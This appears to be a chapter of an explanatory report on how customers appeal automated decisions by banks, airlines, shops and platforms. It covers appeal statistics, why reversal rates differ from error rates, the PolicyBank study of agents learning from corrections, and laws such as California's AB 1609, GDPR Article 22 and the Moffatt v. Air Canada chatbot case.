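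## How complaints and appeals correct decisions and change the rules

The customers in those 130 files can still appeal to someone who can change the decision. An appeal can bring in facts that neither the software nor the first employee had. If the company keeps those facts, it can also use them to correct the rule behind the refusal.

### What has to go right in an appeal

The man whose house burned down must complete six steps for his appeal to succeed. He has to learn that the bank froze his account, find out why, reach a reviewer, tell the reviewer about the fire, persuade the reviewer to unfreeze the account, and get other systems to undo the consequences. If each step works nine times in ten, independently of the others, the appeal succeeds only about 53% of the time (0.9⁶).

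He learns of the freeze quickly because his card stops working. The airline passenger who travelled by coach learned of her cancellation at the airport, after someone else had bought her seat. Other customers never find out. A platform can "shadow ban" a seller by showing her listings to fewer people without telling her, and she may think that demand has fallen.

The reason a customer receives may be too vague to answer. One online shopping platform told customers only that it had blocked their purchase "due to customer-related issues". EU law requires online platforms to state the facts they relied on, whether they used automation, which rule applied and how the user can seek redress, according to *Record Sufficiency* (2026). *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) summarises earlier research which found that platforms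 often cite their terms of service without naming the exact provision. Even an exact reason may not help with an unanticipated case. The woman with the torn shirt could be given the right rule, "Refused: condition", and still not know that a photograph of the parcel would help her.

A company can make the reviewer hard to reach by setting a short deadline or sending every complaint back to the chatbot. It can also stop accepting complaints from people who make too many. *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, a post by the blogger Maynard, totals the figures that large platforms publish under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA). In the second half of 2025, the platforms recorded about 1.65 million suspensions for "manifestly unfounded complaints", 1.5 million of them at YouTube. Many of these users were probably abusing the system, but a user who has lost the right to complain cannot report a real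 mistake.

Letting customers add facts matters most in a case the designers did not anticipate. The bank's appeal form needs a place for the fire report and the messages attached to the payments. The reviewer needs time to read them and the authority to act on them, which many frontline employees lack.

Unfreezing the account does not cancel the late fee on the man's rent. The bank may also have warned other banks about him, and he may still be labelled a criminal in its training data. Similarly, police kept acting on theft reports against Hertz customers after the company had found the cars. To undo a decision completely, a company needs a list of every system and organisation it told, so that it can send each one the correction.

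### Four kinds of review

A customer who challenges a decision may get a second automated check, a review by an employee, a decision by an ombudsman or a court judgment. An ombudsman is an independent body that settles disputes between customers and firms.

| Review | Cost to the customer | Typical speed | Independence | Power to bind the firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second automated check | Almost none | Seconds | None | Whatever the firm has programmed |
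| Internal human review | Mostly time | Hours to weeks | Low, because the firm employs the reviewer | Whatever the firm has delegated |
| Ombudsman | Free at the UK's financial ombudsman | Months | High | Binding in the UK if the customer accepts the decision |
| Court | Fees and perhaps a lawyer | Months to years | Highest | Binding |

A second automated check helps when the data has changed, for instance because a late payment has arrived. If the record is the same, a rule engine will give the same answer, so the coach passenger would lose her flight again. A language-model agent could read her explanation and make a better decision. But two runs of the same agent can reach different results, so a second run might also reverse a correct decision by chance.

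Internal review is the most practical way to handle a complaint about a shirt or a missed flight, because an employee can telephone the customer and look at new evidence the same day. But the firm decides how much the reviewer may change and pays for every refund the reviewer grants, so it has an incentive to limit refunds. Outside review can change that incentive, even for customers who never use it.

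The UK's Financial Ombudsman Service charges a firm £650 for each case after its first three, according to Credit Connect's *FOS complaints hit a two year low following overhaul of rules*. Few complaints get that far. Financial firms received 1.87 million complaints in the second half of 2025, as Jones (2026) reports in *Financial services complaints creep up by 0.9%*, while the Financial Ombudsman Service received 93,600 in the same six months, or one for every twenty. If one rejected complaint in twenty reached the ombudsman, each rejection would cost a firm an average of:

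0.05 × £650 = £32.50

The firm would then save money by paying any claim smaller than that without checking whether the customer was right. The true figure is probably higher, because the 1.87 million include complaints that firms settled in the customer's favour. For a claim of several thousand pounds, a fee of this size gives the firm much less reason to concede.

The Financial Ombudsman Service reports that, in April to June 2026, it closed 51% of its cases within three months of starting an investigation. That is faster than most courts, but far too slow for someone who needs money for food. Customers generally have to complain within six years of the event, or within three years of when they should have realised they had reason to complain, if that is later. In 2026, the High Court ruled that the ombudsman could not reach further back by treating a bank's failure to correct an old loan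 as a new event, according to Mondaq's *Turning Back Time*.

Users of online platforms in the EU can take a dispute to an out-of-court settlement body. It is cheaper and faster than a court, but it cannot force the platform to comply.

### How many people appeal, and how many win

Official figures exist for three very different services, but they don't separate decisions made by software from those made by people, or unanticipated cases from ordinary mistakes.

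| Decision | Period | How many went to review | Decided for the user or patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU platforms, internal appeal | About two years to February 2026 | 165 million decisions | 30% |
| EU platforms, out-of-court body | First half of 2025 | Over 1,800 disputes | 52% of closed cases |
| UK financial ombudsman | Year to March 2026 | 214,600 new complaints | 30% |
| US Medicare Advantage denials | 2024 | 11.5% of denials | 80.7%, fully or partly |

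The platform figures come from the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). They cover decisions to remove or restrict posts, listings and accounts. In the first half of 2025, 99% of these decisions enforced the platforms' own terms rather than a law. Appeal outcomes vary widely between services. In the second half of 2025, by Maynard's count, SHEIN reversed 93.5% of the decisions that users appealed, Amazon 67.1% and YouTube 9.6%. Google Search reported 17.8 million complaints but no outcomes.

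The platforms reported all of these numbers themselves. Trujillo and colleagues checked the reports of the eight largest social media platforms and found problems with consistency and completeness in every one. YouTube, for example, reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents. The study did not cover Amazon or SHEIN, and an error in counting users doesn't prove an error in counting appeals. Still, these problems are a reason to treat the reversal rates as approximate.

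In Britain, the ombudsman upheld 30% of complaints, down from 34% the year before, according to the Financial Ombudsman Service's *Financial Ombudsman resolved more than 220,000 cases in the last year*. The rate depends heavily on which cases the ombudsman closes. In April to June 2026 it fell to 26% because the ombudsman closed a batch of unsuccessful complaints about commission on car loans; without them it would have been 30%. *Ombudsman backs consumers in over half of home insurance claims* (Visavadia, 2026) reports research by the consumer group Which? that found the ombudsman sided with customers in more than half of home insurance cases.

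Medicare Advantage is the private alternative to the US government's health insurance for older people. Its insurers often require a patient or doctor to get approval before an expensive treatment. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reports that insurers wholly or partly refused 4.1 million of these requests for approval. The share of refusals that patients or doctors appealed ranged from 1.6% at Kaiser to 19.9% at CVS.

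KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that 67% of Medicare Advantage appeals to the largest insurers succeeded in 2025. The figures exclude urgent requests and smaller insurers, so the drop from the earlier 80.7% may not be real. Appeals succeeded less often in Medicaid managed care (47%) and on the federal insurance marketplace (43%). When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds a denial, the case automatically goes to an outside reviewer, which does not happen in the other two markets. The inspector general of the US health department has suggested that this encourages insurers to look at appeals more carefully. The comparison supports that explanation but does not prove it, because the three markets serve different patients and may attract different appeals.

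### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

Maynard calls the reversal rate the closest thing in the platforms' reports to "a self-graded error rate". But a reversal rate describes only the decisions that somebody appealed. Suppose two shops each refuse 1,000 returns, and each receives 39 appeals, of which 20 succeed. Both have a reversal rate of 51%. At the first shop, 50 refusals were wrong and 40% of those customers appealed. At the second, 400 were wrong but only 5% appealed. If reviewers judge every appeal correctly, the number of wrong refusals is:

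successful appeals / share of wrongly refused customers who appeal

This gives 20 / 0.40 = 50 for the first shop and 20 / 0.05 = 400 for the second. Neither shop can work out its error rate from its appeals, because neither knows the denominator.

The Medicare Advantage figures imply about 470,000 appeals and about 380,000 reversals in 2024, which leaves a similarly wide range for the share of denials that were wrong. The share is 9% if every denial that nobody appealed was correct, and 98% if all of those denials would have been reversed on appeal. The true share is presumably far from both ends, but the appeals cannot narrow the range. Known reversals make up only 0.7% of all 52.8 million decisions, but this leaves out wrong approvals, which patients have no reason to appeal.

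A reversal also doesn't always mean that the first decision was wrong on the facts available. KFF notes that the original request may have lacked a necessary document. A firm may also give way because paying costs less than arguing, or the reviewer may be wrong. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026) points out that internal reversals understate a platform's mistakes, because outside bodies also find decisions that the platform reviewed and wrongly upheld. But the users who take a dispute outside are few and self-selected. Maynard counted about one out-of-court dispute for every 3,000 internal complaints decided.

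Reviewing a random sample of the refusals that nobody appealed would show the difference between the two shops. In a sample of 100, the first shop would find about 3 mistakes and the second about 40.

### Building systems that people can contest

Several legal scholars and designers have proposed ways to improve appeals. *Technological Due Process* (Danielle Citron, 2008) examines American public agencies that used software to decide cases officials had once decided. Citron wanted each system to keep an audit trail of the facts and rules behind every decision, and officials hearing appeals to explain how far they had relied on the computer. In the coach passenger's case, an audit trail would show that the airline cancelled her flight because of the status "no-show", and an employee could then ask why the gate agent had chosen it. The trail would not include the coach, because no system had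 recorded it.

Marco Almada argued in *Human Intervention in Automated Decision-Making* (2019) that a right to human intervention means little unless designers prepare for it while they build the system, an approach he called contestability by design. Kars Alfrink and colleagues turned the idea into a framework in *Contestable AI by Design* (2022). The framework includes controls that let people influence a decision, explanations, a way to request human review, and tools that let outsiders examine the system. It also covers developers' practices, such as monitoring the system after launch. A returns form built this way might let the customer answer "It arrived like this" before the program refuses her, so she wouldn't have to appeal.

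Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, compared existing procedures for contesting decisions by how precisely the law sets out the steps of an appeal and whether it also gives the person substantive grounds for winning. Both matter to the woman with the torn shirt. A law could require the company to answer her within fourteen days, and the company could comply by replying on the third day that its program had applied the policy correctly. She also needs a ground such as "the policy defeats its own purpose in my case", and a reviewer who can accept it.

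These proposals have drawbacks. Someone has to read everything customers type into a free-text box, and audit trails and outside scrutiny can show fraudsters which fields to manipulate. More fundamentally, all of these tools except monitoring and outside scrutiny help only the customers who use them.

### Does it matter who decides?

Companies often assume that customers mind a refusal less if it comes from a person. *Thumbs Up or Down*, by Yalcin, Lim, Puntoni and van Osselaer, tested this in ten studies. Participants applied for things such as a loan or a club membership, learned that either a person or an algorithm had accepted or rejected them, and then rated the company.

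According to Knowledge at Wharton, approved applicants thought better of the company when a person made the decision than when an algorithm did, while rejected applicants were about equally unhappy either way. The researchers attribute this to how people protect their self-esteem. Applicants can more easily feel special when a person approves them, they suggest, but can easily blame either a person or an algorithm for a rejection. An algorithm with a human name and a cartoon face pleased approved applicants about as much as a real person did.

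The Rotterdam School of Management (2022) reports that customers reacted less positively to approval by an algorithm than to approval by a person, even when they were told that an employee was monitoring the algorithm. When nobody told participants who had decided, they assumed it was a person.

A company that has an employee deliver the same refusal should therefore not expect customers to think much better of it. However, the studies measured opinions of a company after an application and did not test appeals. Someone with an unusual case may care less about who decides than about whether the decision-maker can consider a fact that the form left out.

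Explanations have clearer effects, though they don't necessarily help a customer correct a mistake. INSEAD Knowledge's *How to Appease Your Customers After Your Algorithm Rejects Them* describes a field experiment at the shopping platform that blocked purchases because of "customer-related issues". The platform's algorithm blocked a purchase when it classified the buyer as having too little money in their account. For every seventh of 16,399 blocked purchases, the researchers added a sentence saying that the company blocks such purchases "to ensure the financial well-being of our customers".

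Every customer who received the standard message contacted support, which is an unusually high proportion. Customers who received the extra sentence were 7.4% less likely to contact support, and their inquiries were closed almost two hours sooner. About 2,340 purchases came with the longer message, so the sentence prevented roughly 170 inquiries. It contained no facts about the customer's account, so it could not have helped anyone spot an error. If the algorithm had misjudged some of those 170 cases, the platform lost its chance to learn of those errors from the customers. The share of customers who completed their purchase did not fall, so the message probably did them little harm in this case.

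Laboratory tests by the same researchers suggest that a more detailed explanation is worth giving when people can try again. Participants took a visual perception test, and some of those who failed were allowed to retake it. These participants were more likely to do so, and more satisfied, if they knew exactly where they had gone wrong. Those who could not retake the test were just as satisfied with an explanation of its purpose. Even an openly unfair explanation for some extra work pleased people more than no explanation. Satisfaction is therefore a poor measure of whether an appeal procedure works, because a company can raise it without correcting any decisions.

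### Turning one exception into a better rule

A successful appeal gives the woman her refund, but it helps the next customer only if the shirt company records its reason for the exception in a form that someone will later use.

Reason codes are the simplest way to find patterns in reversed decisions. Each time a reviewer reverses a refusal, they choose a code such as "damaged on arrival" or "wrong item sent". If 35 of 60 reversals over three months are coded "damaged on arrival", the company can see that its return form needs a question about delivery damage. But the list of codes, like the form, doesn't cover cases its designers did not anticipate. These end up under "other", so a manager should read every case in that category, however few there are.

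In a precedent file, reviewers record the facts, result and reason for each unusual case, and later reviewers search the file before they decide. If a shirt arrives smelling of someone else's perfume, the reviewer might write: "Refunded, because the smell was there on delivery and the rule is meant to stop people wearing shirts before returning them." The next reviewer can apply that reason to a shirt with make-up on the collar. Similar cases then get similar results without a new rule for each one, but reviewers will also follow a mistaken precedent, so somebody needs to be able to remove it.

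When a kind of case becomes common, the company can revise the policy itself. It might define "original condition" as the condition on delivery and ask for a photograph of any damage. Before applying the new rule, the company can test it alongside the old one for a month and have employees read the cases where the results differ. They might find that the new rule would also allow returns of shirts that customers tore while opening the parcel with a knife. The company, which had not considered such cases, would then have to decide who should pay for those shirts.

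### PolicyBank

*PolicyBank* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) automates part of this process for language-model agents. It assumes that a company tests an agent before launch and that a developer corrects the agent when it follows the written policy but does something the company does not want. A second model, called the Policy Agent, reads the conversation and the correction, then adds or revises a note about the action concerned. The note states when the action applies, what to check, who is eligible and what to do. The customer service agent looks up these notes during later conversations.

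The researchers searched the airline and shop tasks in τ-bench for ones where the expected answer departed from the written policy. They found three kinds of gaps. A policy can give examples that the agent mistakes for a complete list, leave out an exception, or make one thing depend on another when the company meant them to be separate. For example, the shop's policy allowed a customer to exchange an item only for a different version of the same product, so a customer with a broken chair could not get an identical one.

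For each such task, Choi and colleagues wrote three variations, which they call sister tasks: a simpler version, the same problem with a different customer, and a more complicated version. The variations test whether the agent has learned a rule or only the answer to one case. The table gives the share of sister tasks that agents completed with and without PolicyBank.

| Service and model | Without | With PolicyBank |
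|---|---|---|
| Airline, Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 74% |
| Airline, Claude Opus 4.5 | 30% | 72% |
| Shop, Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | 83% |
| Shop, Claude Opus 4.5 | 47% | 78% |

Performance on the original tasks stayed about the same or improved slightly. With clarifications written by people, Gemini completed 90% of the airline's sister tasks, so PolicyBank closed (74 − 1) / (90 − 1) = 82% of the gap. Gemini was less reliable with PolicyBank, though, succeeding in all four attempts on 48% of tasks, compared with 87% with the human clarifications.

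The developer's explanation accounted for most of the difference. When the developer marked answers only as right or wrong, Gemini's success rate on related airline tasks was 31%. A shop that records "appeal upheld" without a reason gives its software just as little information.

One of the notes shows how a correction can go too far. The airline's policy promised a full refund to insured passengers who cancelled for health or weather reasons, and the agent refused a passenger who had another reason. After the developer corrected this refusal, the Policy Agent broadened the rule so much that the agent later allowed a voluntary cancellation it should have refused. A second correction limited refunds to unforeseen reasons. Even this limit doesn't clearly separate the cases, because one of the related tasks that should have ended in a refund gave "change of plans" as the reason.

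PolicyBank also depends on the developer being right. Choi and colleagues treated the benchmark's expected answers as what the airline wanted, although others had listed the same discrepancies as errors in the benchmark. One correction taught the agent to compensate delayed passengers who kept their booking. The benchmark's maintainers later reversed their answer on that clause, so an agent that had learned the correction would now fail. A company that lets its agent learn from appeals has to decide whose corrections count, and it can hardly rely on customers who want refunds to supply them. The sister tasks also came immediately after the corrected one, whereas in a real service the next similar case might arrive months later, after many other revisions.

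### Customers who do not complain

A company that learns only from appeals will improve its rules for the kinds of people who appeal. Suppose a bank's software has two faults. The first affects 100 business customers, of whom 40% complain. The second affects 400 recent immigrants, of whom 5% complain. The bank receives 40 complaints about the first fault and 20 about the second, so a manager who ranks faults by complaints will fix the first one, even though the second harms four times as many people.

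People may not appeal because they don't know they can, write poorly in the language of the form, or don't have time. Those who do appeal may not be treated equally, since language-model agents gave slightly better results to more extraverted customers. Professional representatives don't necessarily remove these inequalities. The UK's Financial Ombudsman Service reported that in 2024/25 it upheld about 37% of complaints that consumers brought themselves and 27% of those from professional representatives. The lower rate may be because the representatives argued badly or took on weaker cases.

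Customers now use AI to write their complaints. The ombudsman expects 228,600 new complaints this financial year, 15% more than it budgeted for, and thinks AI is part of the reason, according to LBC's *Cost of living and AI behind rising complaints, says financial ombudsman*. The ombudsman says AI can help people explain their concerns but also produces long, repetitive or inaccurate submissions that take more work to handle. AI could bring in customers who would otherwise have stayed silent, but it could also make everyone wait longer.

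When an appeal exposes a fault in a rule, a company can also help customers who were refused under that rule but never complained. After the shirt company changes its definition of "original condition", it can write to everyone it refused under the old definition and ask whether their shirt arrived damaged. The company can't tell from its database which shirts arrived torn, but it can find the address of every customer whose refusal was recorded as "condition".

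## What the law requires: access to a person and power to change the result

A company that writes to those customers usually does so voluntarily. The law may require a company to do any of three things: let a customer reach a person, have a person reconsider a decision, or answer for what its software said or did, generally by paying compensation. Reaching a person is of little use to the woman with the torn shirt unless she also has one of the other two rights, but much of the lawmaking on customer service in 2026 dealt only with access to a person.

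### California's 15-minute rule

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Right to Human Customer Service Act (AB 1609) on 28 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The enacted text, in CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026), covers businesses with more than $500 million in national gross annual revenue and protects customers whose account address is in California. During business hours, these businesses must offer a simple way to ask for a person, such as a menu option or a spoken request, on every customer service channel. They may not present a chatbot as human.

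When a customer asks for a person, the company must make a good faith effort either to connect her within 15 minutes or to give her an appointment within one business day. It must make the same effort to keep any later hold under 15 minutes and the total wait under an hour. The 15-minute limit doesn't apply to emails, web forms or voicemail, and a company without a telephone service on 1 January 2027 doesn't have to start one if customers can promptly reach a person in another way.

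A company meets the good faith test if it uses "commercially reasonable and practicable standards" designed to achieve compliance, so one missed deadline is not necessarily a violation. Emergencies, outages and unforeseen events also excuse noncompliance. The act exempts credit bureaus, hospitals' communications about health care, and telephone and water services that comply with certain state utility rules. Its definition of services also excludes those with a free option.

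Only public prosecutors can enforce the act, with penalties of up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. The act doesn't define how to count violations. If a court treated each of 100 stranded callers as a separate violation, the maximum would be $995,000 (5,000 + 99 × 10,000). Customers cannot sue under the act, but National Law Review points out that they might use it as the basis for a claim under California's Unfair Competition Law. That law requires a plaintiff to have lost money or property, which someone who spent an hour on hold may find hard to show.

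An early version of the bill set the limit at five minutes and required companies to run a complaints process for customers who could not get through to anyone. Legislators dropped the complaints process. The complaints could have shown companies which customers their systems were shutting out.

### New York City's proposal

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection proposed its own rule on 20 October 2026. According to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs*, businesses would have to begin every automated interaction with a disclosure, let customers reach a person in one step, such as pressing 0 or saying "agent", and give an estimated waiting time. The city would treat an automated system that offers no way to reach a person as a deceptive practice. Penalties would start at $525 and reach $3,500 by the third violation.

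The proposal sets no time limit, but it would require merchants to keep logs for three years showing whether each interaction offered a transfer, whether the customer used it, and whether the customer then reached a person, a queue or another route. An inspector could use these logs to find a company whose "agent" command never leads to an agent, which would otherwise take many complaints to establish.

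PYMNTS also reports that the rule would not cover companies under exclusive federal jurisdiction, such as airlines and national banks. It would therefore not help the passenger who travelled by coach, or the man whose house burned down if his bank is a national one. California's act does not exempt airlines, but an airline could argue that the act cannot apply to it because federal law bars states from regulating airline prices, routes and services.

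### Who answers the call

Neither measure requires the person who answers to be able to change anything. AB 1609 defines a customer service agent as a natural person who provides direct service or support as an employee, contractor or representative of the business, and the definition doesn't mention authority. The shirt company could therefore comply by connecting the woman within four minutes to a contractor who can see her order but cannot issue a refund. The one-hour limit on waiting includes "escalation queues", so the legislators evidently expected some transfers to more senior staff. But the company does not have to staff those queues with anyone who can approve the return.

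The deadline also does not depend on how soon the damage becomes permanent. If the airline's service desk is closed on the Sunday of the coach passenger's flight, an appointment on Monday would satisfy the act.

Access still matters because a customer has to reach a person before she can mention the crushed parcel. *Every customer should have the right to reach a human* (Elliott, 2026) describes a PayPal customer, Amy Pollick, who lost $125 to hackers. An automated assistant told her that it could not process her request and offered to connect her to a person. She typed "Yes" four times, and each time it repeated the offer. A duty to provide a working route to a person addresses that fault, but it doesn't determine whether she gets her $125 back.

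In *Customer service chatbots* (2026), an analysis of the bill, California Senate Judiciary Committee staff wrote of chatbots that "everybody hates them". The experiments described earlier suggest that the main thing people dislike is being transferred. A law that guarantees a transfer but not a solution may therefore leave much of that annoyance in place.

### Human contact in EU law

Mason Hayes & Curran's *New rights for financial services consumers introduced* (2026) explains that Irish regulations signed on 3 July 2026 put into national law Directive 2023/2673, which concerns financial services sold online or by telephone. The directive's right to talk to a human instead of a chatbot does not cover other purchases, such as clothes, although Wilson's *EU gives consumers right to talk to human instead of AI chatbot* (2026), on the Irish news site Newstalk, reported that month that shoppers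 would soon have this right under new EU rules. Ireland missed the 19 December 2025 deadline for adopting the rules, which were due to apply from 19 June 2026, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Click, Cancel, Comply*.

The directive's adopted text (Council of the EU, 2023) adds Article 16d to the EU's general law on consumer rights. If a trader uses online tools, the consumer can obtain human intervention before signing the contract and, "in justified cases", afterwards. The recitals, which explain the directive's aims, mention contract renewals, "major difficulties for the consumer" and a need for further explanation as possible cases, provided the burden on the trader is not undue.

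Article 16d is about "adequate explanations", which should help a consumer judge whether a contract suits them. The fire victim could argue that a frozen account is a major difficulty, but an employee who explains the account terms to him may have done everything the article requires without unfreezing the account. When an initial agreement leads to a series of similar operations, as a bank account leads to payments, the directive's rules cover only the initial agreement. The trader does have to prove that it met its duty to explain.

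LexisNexis' *EU consumer law and AI chatbots* noted in June 2025 that EU consumers had no right to human contact that applied across all sectors. The European Commission proposed one on 11 November 2026 as part of a Digital Fairness Act. Consumers would have the right to communicate with a human in customer service, according to Cyprus Mail's *EU to ban misleading online sales tactics and subscription traps* (2026). The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* describes a narrower right, for existing customers who cannot find a solution to their problem. Neither account describes a right to have staff reconsider a decision.

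The proposal is a regulation, so it would apply directly in every member state without national legislation, the step that delayed Ireland. *The Digital Fairness Act* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026) explains that the Commission could fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover for certain widespread infringements, and that the rules would apply 12 months after the act entered into force. As of mid-November 2026, the European Parliament and the Council had not taken positions on the proposal.

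### The right to have a decision reconsidered

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. When the company relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. The GDPR generally gives the company a month to respond.

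A frozen bank account probably affects someone significantly enough for the law to apply, while a refused refund for a shirt probably does not. Even the fire victim might wait a month for an answer. If the bank relied on a law against money laundering, his safeguards would depend on that law.

The word "solely" in Article 22 seemed to let companies avoid the rule by having an employee sign off on whatever the software produced. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made this harder in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a loan to someone with a poor SCHUFA score. The agency argued that it only calculated scores and that lenders made the decisions. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, Article 22 might cover neither the refusal, because a person at the lender made it, nor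 the score, because it was only preparation. The lender also could not tell the applicant how the score worked, because it did not know.

The judgment could affect a bank that buys fraud scores from a supplier and blocks every account above a threshold. The court gave no figure for how heavily the bank must rely on the score for the judgment to apply, but in the case before it, a poor score led to a refusal almost every time.

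In February 2025 the same court ruled on the case of an Austrian customer who was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. It held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the check had used their data, and that a complicated formula was not enough. The explanation could, for example, describe how different data would have changed the result. Because the case concerned Article 22 decisions, it also suggests that Article 22 can apply even when little money is at stake. But such an explanation covers only the data the software used, so the fire victim would not learn from it that he should send his fire report.

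In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of conditions under which companies may make fully automated decisions. Under the proposal, a decision could be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it instead. The proposal kept the rights to human intervention and to contest the decision, so it would mainly affect how often companies use such decisions rather than what happens afterwards.

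Other laws attach similar rights to different decisions.

| Law | Decisions covered | What the customer can obtain |
|---|---|---|
| EU Consumer Credit Directive 2023/2225, Article 18 | Credit checks that involve automated processing of personal data | An explanation, a chance to respond, and a review of the check and the credit decision |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 20 | Online platforms' restrictions on content and accounts | A free internal appeal, available for at least six months, that software alone may not decide |
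| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Significant decisions without meaningful human involvement | Information, a chance to respond, human intervention, and a way to contest the decision |
| Colorado SB 26-189, from January 2027 | Consequential decisions against the consumer | Review by a trained person who can overturn the decision |

Unlike Article 22, the credit directive applies whenever a credit check involves automated processing, even if an employee also takes part. Its rules replaced the 2008 rules on 20 November 2026 and extend to small loans and buy-now-pay-later schemes, according to *Distance Marketing of Financial Services Directive (EU) 2023/2673*, a page by Malta's consumer authority (MCCAA). If a lender refuses an EU customer credit to buy a shirt, the customer can therefore demand a human review, but the directive gives no equivalent right if the shop later refuses to take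 the shirt back.

The Digital Services Act covers decisions that a platform bases on illegal content or a breach of its terms. A seller whose listing disappears can use it, but a buyer with a refund dispute generally cannot. Article 21 normally gives out-of-court dispute bodies 90 days to decide, and the platform pays their fees if the user wins. The smallest platforms are exempt from both articles.

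The UK act loosened the rules the country inherited from the EU. Companies that provide the safeguards in the table may now make significant decisions by software alone for almost any lawful reason, unless they use sensitive data such as health records. Customers have the right to challenge an automated decision but no general right to avoid one.

Elliott objects that such rights depend on whether lawmakers have labelled a decision "significant" or "consequential". Decisions about credit, housing and insurance typically qualify, but the decision about Pollick's stolen $125 did not. Elliott also calls California's privacy rules strange, because from 2027 they let a company avoid offering customers an opt-out from certain automated decisions if it offers an appeal to a person who can overturn them. The company chooses whether to offer the appeal, so customers have no right to one. But an appeal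 may help someone with an unusual case more than an opt-out would, because she often has no reason to avoid the software until it has refused her.

### What counts as meaningful human involvement

Most of these rights would be worthless if an employee could satisfy them by clicking "confirm". In guidelines adopted in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities wrote that oversight must be more than a token gesture, and that the reviewer must be "someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision" and should consider all the relevant data. The UK act defines a solely automated decision as one without meaningful human involvement. Anyone assessing whether human involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision relied on profiling, and ministers can add detail through regulations.

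Under California's privacy rules, the reviewer must know how to interpret the software's output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. The shirt company's employee lacks that authority because she has no button to change the decision. If the company gave her one but showed her only the order number and the "no", she would lack the other relevant information. Even with both, she might not have time to analyse any cases if she had to review 400 a day.

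Courts have looked at what reviewers do. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered the case of drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for suspected fraud. Uber argued that its employees had been involved, but the court found that their role was not much more than symbolic. Although the drivers were workers rather than customers, the reasoning would also fit a bank that closes accounts in the same way.

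A company's records can help show whether review is real. At the error rates in the earlier override example, competent reviewers would correct about 12 decisions in 1,000, so a log of 1,000 decisions with no changes would be strong evidence that nobody was reviewing. A log with 12 changes would be weaker evidence of real review, because reviewers could have picked those 12 at random. The legal tests also depend on capable, well-informed people noticing mistakes, and Green found that policymakers had almost never checked whether they do.

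### Liability for what the software said

A customer who cannot get a decision reconsidered may still be able to claim compensation. The best-known case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia decided in February 2024. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It told him that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The reply linked to a page on the airline's website that correctly said passengers could not apply after travelling. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied within the 90 days, but the airline refused.

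Moffatt claimed negligent misrepresentation, so he had to show that the airline owed him a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it was careless, that he reasonably relied on the statement, and that he lost money as a result. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot told him. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and called it "a remarkable submission". The chatbot was part of the airline's website, and Moffatt had no reason to think that one part was less reliable than another. He won C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

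The tribunal hears small claims, and its decisions do not bind other courts. Two weeks later, the regional court in Kiel, Germany, reached a similar conclusion in a dispute between businesses. It held that a company information website was responsible for a false statement about another firm's finances, even though software had produced the statement without human involvement. Both decisions apply ordinary rules to a company that chose to use software, so neither required a special theory of AI.

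The requirement that a customer's reliance be reasonable protects companies to some extent. A customer who talks a chatbot into selling a car for a dollar would struggle to show that he believed the offer. Small sums also protect companies, because few customers will sue over them even if they discover the mistake. If a chatbot misled 1,000 passengers in the same way and 20 of them claimed as much as Moffatt received, the airline would pay about C$16,000 and keep more than C$600,000 that the others had overpaid.

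Liability for a wrong decision, as opposed to a wrong statement, usually comes from older consumer law. Under EU Directive 2019/771, a seller is liable for any defect that existed when the goods were delivered, regardless of its returns policy. If a defect appears within a year of delivery, the law normally presumes that it was there from the start unless the seller proves otherwise. An EU customer with a torn shirt is therefore entitled to a repair or replacement, and to a price reduction or refund if that fails. The presumption helps her establish that the shirt was torn on delivery, which the return form has no field for. But the software will still refuse her, so she has to know about the right.

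The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. It covers injury, damaged property and lost data, so it would not compensate someone whose only loss is a refund or a flight.

### Cost, queues, short calls and security

Business groups opposed AB 1609 in the legislature. In an April letter on behalf of a coalition, CalChamber (2026), the state's chamber of commerce, argued that the bill would raise costs, put employees under stress and make service worse. It also objected that the draft was not limited to paid services, which the final definition largely addresses. The bill's sponsor, the Communications Workers of America, is a union, so the supporters also had a stake in the number of jobs.

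The cost depends on how many customers ask for a person. Suppose a company has a million customer contacts a year, a fifth of those customers ask for an employee, and each conversation costs $6. The total is $1.2 million, or 0.24% of revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold, which is enough for a business with thin margins to notice. *Alexei Klestoff on Proposed NYC Customer Service Chatbot Law* (Davy, 2026) quotes a lawyer who expects companies to keep automating but to save less by doing so. Some of the savings from automation came from customers spending their own time trying to get past the software.

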